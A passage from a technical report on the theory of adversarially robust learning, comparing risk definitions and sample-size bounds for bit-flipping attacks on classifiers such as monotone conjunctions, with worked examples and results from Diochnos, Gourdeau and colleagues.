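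The agnostic guarantee is also of little use when even the best hypothesis in the class has high risk. For example, if the target is a parity function, the distribution is uniform and the adversary can flip one bit, then every function has a risk of at least 1/2, so a learner can meet the guarantee by returning a constant.

### Use in recent theory

Constant-in-the-ball risk is the usual choice in recent learning theory, including the 2026 papers on sample complexity and the work of Zhang and colleagues. Ashtiani and colleagues state the belief behind it, that all permitted alterations of an input share its label. They study a relaxed problem in which the attacker has reach r, but the learner is compared with the hypothesis that does best against a slightly larger reach, (1 + γ)r. In the realizable case, their learner runs RERM at the larger reach and then gives each input the majority label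 in a small region around it. The number of examples it needs is linear in the VC dimension but also grows with the dimension of the inputs and with log(1/γ). Montasser's bound does not depend on the input dimension or γ, and it needs no relaxation.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) uses the same loss without a distribution over inputs. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input, the learner makes a prediction, and the adversary then reveals the original input and its label. If some hypothesis in the class is right on every permitted alteration in every round, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals a dimension of the class that Ashkezari defines. Without an attacker, this dimension reduces to the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure for online learning.

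## Error-region risk

When the target is a parity, a learner that minimises constant-in-the-ball risk does better with a constant function than with the target itself. This conflict disappears if h(z) has to match the true label of the altered input:

error-region risk of h = Pr[h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x)], with x drawn from D.

The error region of h is the set of inputs that h mislabels. An attack on x succeeds when the attacker can move x into this set, so the risk is the probability that an input lies in the error region or within distance ρ of it. Diochnos and colleagues formalised this definition in 2018 and made it their default. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it, and call it exact-in-the-ball risk because h has to equal c on the whole ball around x.

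In the earlier example, the target is x₁ ∧ x₃, the learned hypothesis is x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅, and the distribution is uniform. The error region is the 1/8 of strings whose first, third and fifth bits are 110. Flipping one bit can also move strings with 010, 100 or 111 in those positions into this region, so the risk at ρ = 1 is 1/2. The risk is 7/8 at ρ = 2 and 1 at ρ = 3.

### The target always scores zero

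The target c has an empty error region, so its error-region risk is 0 for every distribution and every ρ. If c is parity, the distribution is uniform and the attacker can flip one bit, the constant function 0 has error-region risk 1, because every string either has label 1 or is one flip away from a string that does. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the constant function has lower risk than parity in this example.

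A class that contains the target therefore always contains a hypothesis with error-region risk zero, so theorists do not need to assume robust realizability separately. However, h has to be right on more inputs, because zero risk requires it to agree with c throughout the ball around every input that occurs, including on strings that D never produces.

A single mistake can also make the risk large. If h mislabels one string z, the attacker can reach z from every input in B(z), so the risk is at least the probability of that ball. For n = 5 and ρ = 1 under the uniform distribution, the ball holds 6 of the 32 strings, so any hypothesis with an error-region risk below 6/32 must equal the target. Gourdeau and colleagues prove the general version, in which the threshold is the smallest probability of any such ball.

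### A triangle inequality

Write R(h, c) for the error-region risk of h when the target is c. For any three functions on the same inputs,

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

To prove this, take an input x that counts towards the left side. Then c₁ and c₂ give different labels to some z in B(x). Since h gives z only one label, it disagrees with c₁ or c₂ at z, so x also counts towards at least one of the risks on the right.

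The inequality is useful when two possible targets agree on the sample. The learner then returns the same h for both, and the risk of h is at least R(c₁, c₂)/2 for one of them. Most of the impossibility results below come from finding two targets that agree on the sample but disagree close to it.

### The distance from constant-in-the-ball risk

Where c is constant on B(x), an attack on x succeeds under both definitions or under neither. The definitions can disagree only on the remaining inputs, which make up the boundary mass of the target. Hence

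|error-region risk − constant-in-the-ball risk| ≤ boundary mass of the target.

If the boundary mass is 2 per cent and the constant-in-the-ball risk is 5 per cent, the error-region risk lies between 3 and 7 per cent. If small changes never alter the true label, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", the boundary mass is 0 and the two risks are equal. All three definitions agree where c is constant on the ball and h is right at x, so prediction-change risk and error-region risk differ by at most the boundary mass plus the error of h.

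The two definitions can give the same risk even when different attacks succeed. For the hypothesis h = x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ and an attacker who can flip one bit, both risks are 1/2. Under both definitions, the attacker succeeds when the first, third and fifth bits are 110 or 111. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the attacker also succeeds on 011 and 101, by making h output 1 although the original label is 0. Under error-region risk, the attacker instead succeeds on 010 and 100, by changing the true label to 1 while h still outputs 0.

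### Three bits that are always equal

The gap between the two risks can be as large as 1. Let the input consist of three bits that are always equal, so that 000 and 111 each occur with probability 1/2. The target copies the first bit, and the attacker may flip one bit. The balls around the two inputs cover all eight strings:

| Input that occurs | Altered input | Target x₁ | Majority of the three bits |
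|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 000 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 110 | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier example with repeated bits, the majority has constant-in-the-ball risk 0 and the target has 1. But the majority's error-region risk is 1, because it disagrees with the target on 100 and 011, and the attacker can reach one of these strings from either input. The target's error-region risk is 0.

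The boundary mass here is 1, so the bound above is tight. The example also shows that constant-in-the-ball risk does not satisfy a triangle inequality. If c₁ and c₂ both equal x₁ and h is the majority, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

Now suppose the learner knows only that the target copies one of the bits. The three candidates x₁, x₂ and x₃ give the same labels to 000 and to 111, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them. Flipping the first bit of either input makes x₁ and x₂ disagree, so R(x₁, x₂) = 1. By the triangle inequality, every hypothesis h has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 for one of these two targets. Averaged over all three candidates, the risk of h is at least 2/3, because h can agree with at most one of them on each ball. With k equal bits instead of three, the average is at least 1 − 1/k.

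Ordinary learning is trivial here because each of the three candidates has error 0. Gourdeau and colleagues use a version with two equal bits and random values elsewhere to prove that dictators cannot be robustly learned from any number of examples. The third bit is needed only for the comparison with constant-in-the-ball risk. With two equal bits, the balls around 00 and 11 share the strings 01 and 10, so no hypothesis could bring that risk to 0.

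### Only trivial classes are learnable under every distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if, for each n, it contains at most two functions and these differ on every string. The class of the constant functions 0 and 1 is trivial, and one labelled example identifies its target. They prove that trivial classes are the only ones an algorithm can learn under every distribution, from polynomially many examples, with low error-region risk against an attacker who flips a single bit. The class of dictators is not trivial, so no algorithm can learn it in this sense.

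The proof applies the idea of the equal bits to an arbitrary class:

1. A non-trivial class contains two functions c₁ and c₂ that agree on some string and disagree on another. Walk from the one string to the other, flipping one bit at a time. At some step the walk passes from a string z, where the functions agree, to a neighbour z′, where they disagree.
2. Choose a distribution that almost always produces z. The sample then looks the same for both targets.
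3. Since z′ lies in B(z), R(c₁, c₂) is close to 1. By the triangle inequality, the learner's risk is close to 1/2 or more for one of the two targets.

A learner would fail on a distribution that produces only z, however many examples it received. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this degenerate case by giving every string a positive probability. In their construction, each bit that c₁ or c₂ depends on equals the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, independently of the others, and the remaining bits are random. With n = 100, η = 10⁻⁹ and a million examples, the chance that every relevant bit in the sample matches z is at least 90 per cent. The expected risk, averaged over the two targets, is then about 0.45 or more.

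Under constant-in-the-ball risk, by contrast, Montasser's bound for robustly realizable problems is linear in the VC dimension and holds for every distribution. The two results are compatible because they concern different labels. On the distribution built around z, a learner can get constant-in-the-ball risk close to 0 by giving every string the label of z, which the sample contains. Low error-region risk would also require the label of z′, which the sample almost never contains.

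The impossibility theorem depends on a distribution concentrated on a single spot, so that the learner does not see the surrounding points. The theorem does not rule out robust learning under a fixed distribution such as the uniform one, where the learner sees typical strings from every part of the space.

### How a small error region grows

Under the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, even a small set of strings has a large neighbourhood when n is large. Diochnos and colleagues show that, for any target and any hypothesis with an error of 1 per cent on uniform strings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits raises the error-region risk to at least 50 per cent for large n. For n = 10,000, this is 117 bits, or about 1.2 per cent of the string, and about 234 flips raise the risk to 99 per cent.

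Their proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on the boundary of a set of a given size. In the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary for its area. Harper proved in 1966 that, among sets of bit strings of a given size, Hamming balls gain the fewest strings when every string within distance ρ is added. The error region that grows most slowly is therefore a ball, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones.

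The rest is a calculation with the normal distribution. A uniform string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1 per cent of strings with the fewest ones have at most about 4,884, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A string with 5,000 ones is about 117 flips away from this set, and half of all strings have no more ones than that. In general, if h has error μ, then for large n

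error-region risk ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + 2ρ/√n),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Diochnos and colleagues also give a cruder bound that holds for every n, by which √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) flips are enough to reach a risk of 1/2. For an error of 1 per cent this is 1.52√n.

Even a large reduction in error helps the defender only modestly. Reducing the error from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the number of flips in the large-n formula from 117 to 238. Most error regions also expand much faster than a ball as more flips are allowed. If h is wrong exactly when seven particular bits are all 1, its error is 1/128, and three flips raise the risk to 1/2 however long the string is. If h is wrong exactly on the codewords of Hamming's code, one flip raises the risk to 1.

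*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already described the phenomenon for inputs on high-dimensional spheres, where very accurate models can have errors close to most data points. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that an exact isoperimetric inequality is unnecessary. They need only concentration of measure, the property that every set with probability at least 1/2 grows to cover almost the whole space after a small expansion. They apply it twice:

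- Let E be an error region with probability μ, and suppose that, after an expansion by b, it still covers less than half the space. The inputs farther than b from E then have probability above 1/2, so by concentration their own expansion by b covers all but a tiny fraction of the space. But this expansion cannot touch E. If the tiny fraction is smaller than μ, this is a contradiction, so the expanded region covers at least half the space.
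- A further expansion takes it from one half to almost everything.

The argument gives worse constants than Harper's inequality, but the distances are still of order √n, and it covers many more distributions, including strings of independent bits with unequal probabilities.

### Predicted classes and the target itself

The growth argument does not apply to a learner that finds the target exactly, because an empty error region remains empty when it expands. Under prediction-change risk, the set to expand is a predicted class, so the argument can apply even to this learner, since the target also has classes.

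*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes this version of the argument. It models images as the output of a generator that takes d independent Gaussian numbers as input, and it assumes the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the input by t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class has more than half the probability, an attacker can change the prediction on more than 80 per cent of images by moving each one by at most 2L. With suitable scaling, a typical image has length at least √(d − 1), so when d is large and the generator is smooth, the change is small compared with that length.

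This theorem holds for every function that sorts pictures into classes, including the true labelling. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool human vision too, or no smooth generator with many inputs describes natural images. The second is more credible for photographs, since changes too small to see do not make a person mistake a bus for an ostrich. If so, the theorem does little to explain why neural networks fail on photographs.

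The same calculation works on uniform bit strings. Suppose a function outputs 1 on half of all strings of n = 10,000 bits. For each of the two outputs, about 99 per cent of strings are within 117 bit flips of a string with that output, so an attacker who can flip up to 117 bits can change the output on about 98 per cent of strings. The table compares the bounds under the three definitions for a balanced target and a balanced hypothesis with an error of 1 per cent.

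| Risk at n = 10,000 and ρ = 117 | Set that expands | Hypothesis | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | each predicted class | at least about 0.98 | at least about 0.98 |
| Constant-in-the-ball | each predicted class | at least about 0.98 | at least about 0.98 |
| Error-region | the error region | at least about 0.5 | 0 |

Constant-in-the-ball risk is always at least as large as prediction-change risk, so the constant-in-the-ball row follows from the prediction-change row. The target's entry in the first row is also its boundary mass, so at this budget the assumption that small changes preserve the true label fails on almost every string. An attacker who moves an input into the error region makes the classifier wrong, but may also have changed the true label. Concentration results for error-region risk therefore do not show that most inputs have a misclassified neighbour with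 the same true label.

It is also uncertain how closely real data resemble these spaces. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a bound for points in a cube, which is a better model of pixel values than a sphere. The bound holds only if the data in a class are not concentrated in too small a part of the cube. It is weaker when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, as is usual for images, than when the limit is on Euclidean distance. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the results for spheres, balls and cubes as showing, like the calculation above, that most points lie near another class if a few classes each have non-negligible probability.

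### From concentration to exponential sample sizes

A learner can escape the growth argument by making its error small enough. On bit strings, the bound that holds for every n guarantees the attacker a risk of 1/2 whenever the error is at least e^(−2ρ²/n), so a learner needs an error below this value to avoid that outcome. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) work out how many examples this takes in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*.

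Besides concentration, they assume that the class contains pairs of functions that differ on a very small share of inputs, for a wide range of such shares. Monotone conjunctions have this property under the uniform distribution. The conjunction of k − 1 bits and the same conjunction with one more bit differ on exactly 2^(−k) of all strings. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Let the learner use m examples. Choose two functions c₁ and c₂ that differ with a probability just below 1/(100m).
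2. With probability at least 0.99, the sample contains no input on which they differ, so the learner cannot tell which of them is the target.
3. Whatever h it returns, h is wrong for one of the two targets on at least half of the inputs where they differ. For one fixed target, this happens with probability above 0.49, and the error of h is then at least of order 1/m.
4. By concentration, a budget of order √(n·ln m) raises an error of this size to a risk of 0.99. A learner that withstands budget ρ must therefore have ρ below that order, and solving for m gives m ≥ 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)).

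Here Ω(·) hides a constant factor, and ρ is a number of bits, as in the restatement of the bound in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022). The bound applies even to a learner that only has to achieve a risk of at most 0.9 with probability 0.51.

The table below applies the explicit constants for bit strings to monotone conjunctions on 10,000 uniform bits. For any sample size up to the value in the last column, every learner has some target for which its error-region risk is at least 1/2 with probability above 0.49.

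| Budget ρ | Error that grows to a risk of 1/2 | Sample size that is still too small |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 160,000 |
| 400 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

At 200 flips the bound is useless, but at 500 flips (5 per cent of the string) it requires more examples than any data set could contain. This change happens at budgets a few times √n. A budget of √n·log n requires more than polynomially many examples, and a learner that must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than n needs 2^(Ω(n)) examples. The proof gives no useful bound for budgets of order √n or less, and Diochnos and colleagues left the exact threshold open.

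The lower bound also covers halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, the class for which Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm achieves low prediction-change risk, but the two results concern different distances. With the usual variance of 1 per coordinate, √n flips correspond to a constant distance, and the lower bound becomes strong only at distances well above 1. About 99.7 per cent of Gaussian inputs lie within distance 3 of a hyperplane through the origin, so at such distances the attacker can change the true label of nearly every input.

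Diochnos and colleagues add that, if the halfspaces are defined by exact real numbers, their argument shows that no number of examples is enough for learning. For a learner that returns a halfspace, the reason is that two different hyperplanes through the origin enclose a wedge of errors that touches the true hyperplane almost everywhere. An attacker who can reach the true hyperplane can therefore also reach an error, however thin the wedge is. At ρ = 0.1, the risk is at least about 8 per cent for every such hypothesis except the target. Diochnos and colleagues do not consider this stronger result realistic, because computers store numbers with finite precision.

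They extend the lower bound in three other directions:

- A hypothesis that answers by tossing a coin has a risk of about 1/2, so the bound for a risk of 0.9 cannot cover randomised hypotheses. For these, a similar bound holds with 0.49 in place of 0.9.
- The difficulty is not limited to a few unusual targets. For halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, it affects at least half of them.
- If an attacker can also remove a small, inverse-polynomial share of the training examples, learning can become impossible at any sample size. The attacker deletes every example on which c₁ and c₂ differ, and all remaining labels are correct. The learner then makes an error too large to withstand a later attack with a budget only slightly above √n.

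Since the target has error-region risk zero, these lower bounds also apply to agnostic learning, where the learner competes with the best function in the class. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, even the best function can have high risk, as with parities. The best function also has high risk for every balanced target on 10,000 uniform bits when the attacker can flip 117 of them. A hypothesis that outputs one label on fewer than 1 per cent of strings has an error of at least 0.49, and the attacker can change the prediction of any other hypothesis on at least about half of all strings. Every hypothesis therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least about 0.49. Under error-region risk, a perfect hypothesis exists, but the learner may need exponentially many examples to find it when the attacker has a larger budget.

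## How three definitions score a learned conjunction

Hamming's code and the three equal bits show that the definitions can disagree completely, but these examples are artificial. Diochnos and colleagues test the definitions on an ordinary learning problem. They use two standard algorithms to learn monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, then attack the resulting hypotheses under all three definitions.

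### Shared, missing and superfluous bits

When both the target c and the hypothesis h are monotone conjunctions, only three numbers matter under the uniform distribution:

- s, the number of shared bits, which appear in both c and h;
- u, the number of missing bits, which appear in c but not in h;
- w, the number of superfluous bits, which appear in h but not in c.

The target therefore has |c| = s + u bits and the hypothesis has |h| = s + w. The target outputs 1 with probability 2^(−|c|), the hypothesis with probability 2^(−|h|), and both together with probability 2^(−(s+u+w)). They disagree when exactly one of them outputs 1, so

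error = 2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|) − 2·2^(−(s+u+w)) = (2^u + 2^w − 2)/2^(s+u+w).

Long conjunctions almost always output 0, so even two that share no bits rarely disagree. If each has ten bits, they disagree on about 0.2 per cent of strings.

A smaller example helps check the formulas below. Let the target be x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and the hypothesis x₁ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅, so s = 1 and u = w = 2. The error is 6/32.

### Exact formulas for two of the risks

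Let F(k, ρ) be the probability that k random bits contain at most ρ zeros. If C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t bits out of k, then

F(k, ρ) = (C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, ρ))/2^k,

and F(k, ρ) = 1 once ρ is at least k.

For prediction-change risk, only the zeros among the |h| bits of the hypothesis matter. If there are none, h outputs 1, and the attacker changes the output by flipping any one of these bits. If there are t ≥ 1 zeros, h outputs 0, and the attacker has to turn all t of them into ones. With a budget of at least one flip, the attack therefore succeeds exactly when there are at most ρ zeros:

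prediction-change risk = F(|h|, ρ) for ρ ≥ 1.

An attack under constant-in-the-ball risk also succeeds on the inputs that h already mislabels. We only need to add the errors that prediction-change risk has not counted. At such an input, more than ρ of the hypothesis's bits are 0, so h outputs 0 throughout the ball, and the true label must be 1. All shared and missing bits are then 1, which has probability 2^(−|c|), so the zeros must all be among the superfluous bits. More than ρ of those w bits are 0 with probability 1 − F(w, ρ). Hence

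constant-in-the-ball risk = F(|h|, ρ) + 2^(−|c|)·(1 − F(w, ρ)) for ρ ≥ 1.

Written out for budgets below w, this becomes

2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|)·[C(|h|, 0) + … + C(|h|, ρ) − 2^(−u)·(C(w, 0) + … + C(w, ρ))].

The last sum has a minus sign because it removes the inputs with true label 1 that the prediction-change term already includes. In the five-bit example with one flip, the prediction-change risk is F(3, 1) = 16/32. The only uncounted error is the string 11100, where the target outputs 1 but h outputs 1 only after two flips. The constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 17/32, which matches the formula.

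For ρ ≥ 1, the two risks differ by at most 2^(−|c|), and they are equal once the budget reaches w. With w flips, the attacker can change the prediction at every input that h mislabels.

### Bounds on the error-region risk

To reach the error region, the attacker needs a string on which one conjunction outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. All shared bits must be 1, and either all missing bits are 1 and some superfluous bit is 0, or all superfluous bits are 1 and some missing bit is 0.

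Suppose x has i zeros among the shared bits, j among the missing bits and k among the superfluous bits. The attacker first turns the i shared zeros into ones. If j and k are both positive, the attacker also fills in the smaller group of zeros. If exactly one of j and k is 0, no more flips are needed. If both are 0, both conjunctions now output 1, and the attacker has to break one of them by turning a missing or superfluous bit into 0. When h ≠ c, the number of flips is therefore

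i + min(j, k), plus 1 if j = k = 0.

Diochnos and colleagues use strings of these kinds to prove lower bounds on the risk. They write μ for the error and let v be the smaller of u and w. For h ≠ c, with fractions rounded down:

| Budget ρ | Error-region risk |
|---|---|
| at most s/2 | at least μ·(C(s, 0) + … + C(s, ρ)) |
| s/2 + g, for g from 1 to v/2 | at least (C(v, 1) + … + C(v, g))/2^(v+2) |
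| above s/2 + v/2, up to min(\|h\|, \|c\|) | at least 1/8 |
| above min(\|h\|, \|c\|) | exactly 1 |

The first bound comes from a counting argument. Each string in the error region has all its shared bits equal to 1. Changing t of these bits to 0 can produce C(s, t) different strings, and the attacker can return each one to the error region with t flips.

These bounds can be loose. In the five-bit example with one flip, the second row gives a risk of at least 1/8, but counting strings gives 21/32. For the same hypothesis, the three definitions give risks of 16/32, 17/32 and 21/32.

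A much larger gap appears when the hypothesis contains every bit of the target and many others. Take n = 100, a target of 20 bits and the conjunction of all 100 bits as the hypothesis. The error is about one in a million. With 15 flips, the three risks are:

- prediction-change risk: about 2 × 10⁻¹³;
- constant-in-the-ball risk: about 10⁻⁶;
- error-region risk: about 0.994.

The high error-region risk comes from attacks that change the true label. A typical string has about ten zeros among the target's 20 bits. The attacker turns them into ones, so the true label becomes 1, but h still outputs 0 because many of the other 80 bits are 0. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, 0 still counts as correct because it is the original string's label. The attacker would have to make h output 1, which usually requires turning about 50 zeros into ones.

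An attacker does not need to know h in advance to find such changes. Diochnos and colleagues point out that n queries reveal any monotone conjunction. The attacker submits each string that has a single 0, and h outputs 0 whenever the variable set to 0 is in h. The same queries would reveal c to an attacker who could ask for true labels.

### Robustness as an expected distance

Risk depends on the attacker's budget, so to compare hypotheses with a single number, Diochnos and colleagues define robustness as the expected distance from a random input x to the nearest z that counts as a successful attack. The distance is 0 if x already counts, and infinite if no successful attack exists. On bit strings, robustness equals the sum of (1 − risk) over all budgets ρ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because an input whose nearest attack is t flips away is safe at exactly t of these budgets.

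For prediction-change robustness, the required number of flips is the number of zeros among the bits of h, except that one flip is needed when there are none. On average, half of the bits are 0, which gives

prediction-change robustness = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

Constant-in-the-ball robustness is slightly lower because inputs that h mislabels now have distance 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that it lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Subtracting the distances of the mislabelled inputs from the formula above gives the exact value:

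constant-in-the-ball robustness = |h|/2 − w·2^(−|c|)/2 + 2^(−(s+u+w)).

The correction terms are tiny unless the target is short, so both measures are close to half the size of the hypothesis.

Error-region robustness depends on the length of the shorter conjunction, because the attacker can cause an error by making that conjunction output 1 while leaving at least one bit of the longer one at 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for h ≠ c, this robustness lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1. The flip count above gives a narrower range, from min(|h|, |c|)/4 to min(|h|, |c|)/2 + 1/2. The lower end comes from pairing each bit that only the shorter conjunction contains with a bit that only the longer one contains. Both bits in a pair are 0 with probability 1/4, and each such pair requires at least one flip.

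If h = c, the error region is empty and error-region robustness is infinite. For a target of eight bits, adding one superfluous bit to the hypothesis reduces error-region robustness to 4.5 but increases prediction-change robustness from about 4.0 to 4.5.

### The elimination algorithm under attack

Diochnos and colleagues measure robustness on strings of n = 100 bits. They train the elimination algorithm with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which requires 7,232 examples. They test 30 target sizes, which are every size from 1 to 25, plus 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100. For each size they run 500 trials, each with a new random target and training sample, and estimate the robustness of each learned hypothesis by attacking 10,000 new strings drawn uniformly at random.

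The elimination algorithm never deletes a bit of the target, so u = 0 and the target is never longer than the hypothesis. When h ≠ c, the error-region robustness is then exactly |c|/2 + 2^(−w).

The number of superfluous bits left depends on the number of positive examples, since the algorithm deletes bits only on positive examples. A target of |c| bits labels a fraction 2^(−|c|) of strings as 1, and each superfluous bit has an even chance of surviving each positive example. The table gives approximate values calculated from the formulas for the experiment's set-up. For 12 bits, the last entry covers only runs that miss the target.

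| Bits in the target | Expected positive examples | Average bits in h | Prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball robustness | Error-region robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 4 | infinite |
| 12 | 1.8 | 48 | 24 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 99 | almost 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 100 | 50 | infinite |

For targets of 20 to 99 bits, the sample almost never contains a positive example. Without one, the algorithm deletes nothing and returns its starting hypothesis, the conjunction of all 100 bits. In the experiment, prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball robustness are both about 50 across this range, while error-region robustness is about |c|/2. For a target of 20 bits, the first two are about five times the third. At 99 bits, all three are nearly equal because the target is almost as long as the hypothesis.

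The value of 50 arises because the full conjunction is almost a constant function, not because the algorithm learned anything about the target. The conjunction outputs 0 on all but one of the 2^100 strings, so changing its prediction takes many flips. It also easily satisfies the ordinary accuracy requirement. For targets of 14 to 99 bits, Diochnos and colleagues report an average error below 10⁻⁴, which decreases as the target gets longer.

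For targets of up to eight bits, the algorithm gets enough positive examples to delete every superfluous bit. Even at eight bits, the chance that any of the 92 superfluous bits remains is below one in 10,000. The hypothesis then equals the target in every run, so error-region robustness is infinite, while the other two measures are about 4 or less. Error-region robustness is also infinite for a target of 100 bits, but only because the algorithm's starting hypothesis already equals the target.

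With nine bits, the same calculation predicts that about 95 per cent of runs still find the target exactly. Including their infinite distances would make the average infinite. The finite averages that Diochnos and colleagues plot from nine bits upwards must therefore leave such runs out or cap their distances.

### The swapping algorithm

The second algorithm in the experiment produces much shorter hypotheses. Valiant proposed it in 2009 as part of a model that treats evolution as learning. Diochnos and Turán, in *On Evolvability*, call it the swapping algorithm and analyse how it reaches its hypotheses.

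At each step, the algorithm considers every conjunction it can form by adding a bit to its hypothesis, deleting one, or swapping one for another. It uses a sample to estimate how often each candidate agrees with the target. If some candidates are better than the current hypothesis by more than a set tolerance, it picks one of them at random. Otherwise it picks at random from the current hypothesis and the candidates that are about as good. Unlike elimination, it uses only these scores and not the values of the bits in individual examples.

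The algorithm limits the hypothesis to log₂(3/(2ε)) bits, rounded up, which is 8 for ε = 0.01. If the target has at most eight bits, the algorithm finds it exactly with high probability, so error-region robustness is again infinite. If the target is longer, an eight-bit hypothesis still has an error below 1 per cent, because the hypothesis and the target both output 0 on nearly all strings.

With a long target, the hypothesis h grows to the size limit even if it picks the wrong bits. Diochnos and Turán show that when at least two of the target's bits are missing from h, adding a bit outside the target improves the score. The extra bit makes h output 1 less often, and most of the strings on which h outputs 1 have true label 0. They also prove that for a target of more than eight bits, the best hypotheses of at most eight bits are those made of any eight target bits.

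For a target of nine bits, such a hypothesis is missing one bit. Its error-region robustness is 4.5, and the other two measures are about 4.0. Error-region robustness is higher because of the strings on which the missing bit is 1. On those strings, once the attacker has made h output 1, the target also outputs 1, so the attacker needs one more flip to create an error. For a target of 20 bits, at least 12 bits are missing. They are all 1 on at most one string in 4,096, so all three measures are close to 4.

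The algorithm may still keep some superfluous bits when the target is long, because replacing one with a missing bit improves the score too little to exceed the tolerance. This hardly affects the comparison, because a long target outputs 0 almost everywhere. An attacker can therefore usually create an error by making h output 1, which the other two definitions also require on most strings.

Diochnos and colleagues find this near agreement in their experiment for targets of 20 to 99 bits, and small differences for targets of 9 to 19 bits. Elimination produces a long hypothesis, often much longer than the target, so |h| is often much larger than min(|h|, |c|). The swapping algorithm never produces a hypothesis longer than the target, so min(|h|, |c|) equals |h|. How much the choice of definition matters for a given target therefore depends on the learning algorithm.

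The three definitions agree on which algorithm gives the more robust hypothesis. For a target of 50 bits, the swapping algorithm's hypothesis has a robustness of about 4 under all three. The full conjunction that elimination returns has a robustness of 25 under the error-region definition and 50 under the other two. Diochnos and colleagues observe that elimination's hypotheses are at least as robust as the swapping algorithm's throughout the experiment, and usually much more robust.

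### How far the comparison applies

Conference reviewers of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues questioned how much these differences matter in practice. One objected that work on adversarial examples usually concerns changes that preserve the correct class, and that the definitions coincide for such changes. This reviewer also noted that a uniform distribution over bit strings would correspond to completely random images. Another asked for a learning problem in which the robustness of a monotone conjunction is essential, and did not think the authors' reply had settled the question of significance.

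The first objection is correct for photographs with invisible changes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) treats the same three definitions as nearly equivalent in its own setting. The objection does not apply to the conjunctions in the experiment. With a target of 20 bits, flipping ten bits, only a tenth of the string, is enough to change the true label of more than half of all strings. A researcher who reported a robustness of 50 for the full conjunction would miss all the errors that these flips expose.

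The experiment uses as many examples as ordinary accuracy requires and tests only two algorithms. A larger sample would contain more positive examples, so elimination could find longer targets exactly, and another algorithm might do better with the same sample. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the 2018 work does not address how many examples or how much computation robust learning requires. Diochnos and colleagues gave lower bounds on the number of examples in 2019.

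## How many examples each definition demands for conjunctions

The experiment in the previous section used only as many examples as ordinary accuracy requires. A learner that must also withstand an attacker may need far more examples or none, depending on how risk is defined. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, examples are irrelevant under constant-in-the-ball risk, while the number needed under error-region risk grows exponentially with the attacker's budget.

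### Twenty bits and ten flips

The table compares a target of 20 bits with the constant function 0 when an attacker can flip ten bits.

| Function | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million | 0.588 |
| The target itself | 0.588 | 0 |

The constant does far better than the target under constant-in-the-ball risk, but worse under error-region risk. The figure 0.588 is F(20, 10), the probability that at most ten of the target's 20 bits are 0. Nearly all of these strings have true label 0, and the attacker can change the label to 1 by setting all 20 bits to 1. The target's output changes with the label, which is a failure under constant-in-the-ball risk, while the constant's output stays the same, which is a failure under error-region risk.

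The same calculation works for a target of k bits and any budget ρ ≥ 1. The constant 0 has constant-in-the-ball risk 2^(−k) and error-region risk F(k, ρ). The target has constant-in-the-ball risk F(k, ρ) and error-region risk 0. For a single flip, F(k, 1) is (k + 1)/2^k, so the target's constant-in-the-ball risk is k + 1 times that of the constant 0. Gourdeau proves this case by adding up the strings on which each one fails. The target fails on every string with label 1 and every string with exactly one zero among the target's k bits, while the constant 0 fails only on the strings with label 1.

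### No function does better than the constant

Gourdeau's result compares the constant 0 with the target when the adversary can flip one bit. More generally, for every budget ρ ≥ 1, no function has lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the constant 0. This extension is a short deduction made for this report, not taken from the literature.

Choose one bit of the target, say the first. Pair each string x that has label 1 with the string x′ obtained by flipping that bit. The target requires the bit to be 1, so x′ has label 0. No string belongs to two pairs. Now consider what a hypothesis h outputs on x:

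- If h(x) = 0, then h is wrong on x itself, so x counts towards the risk.
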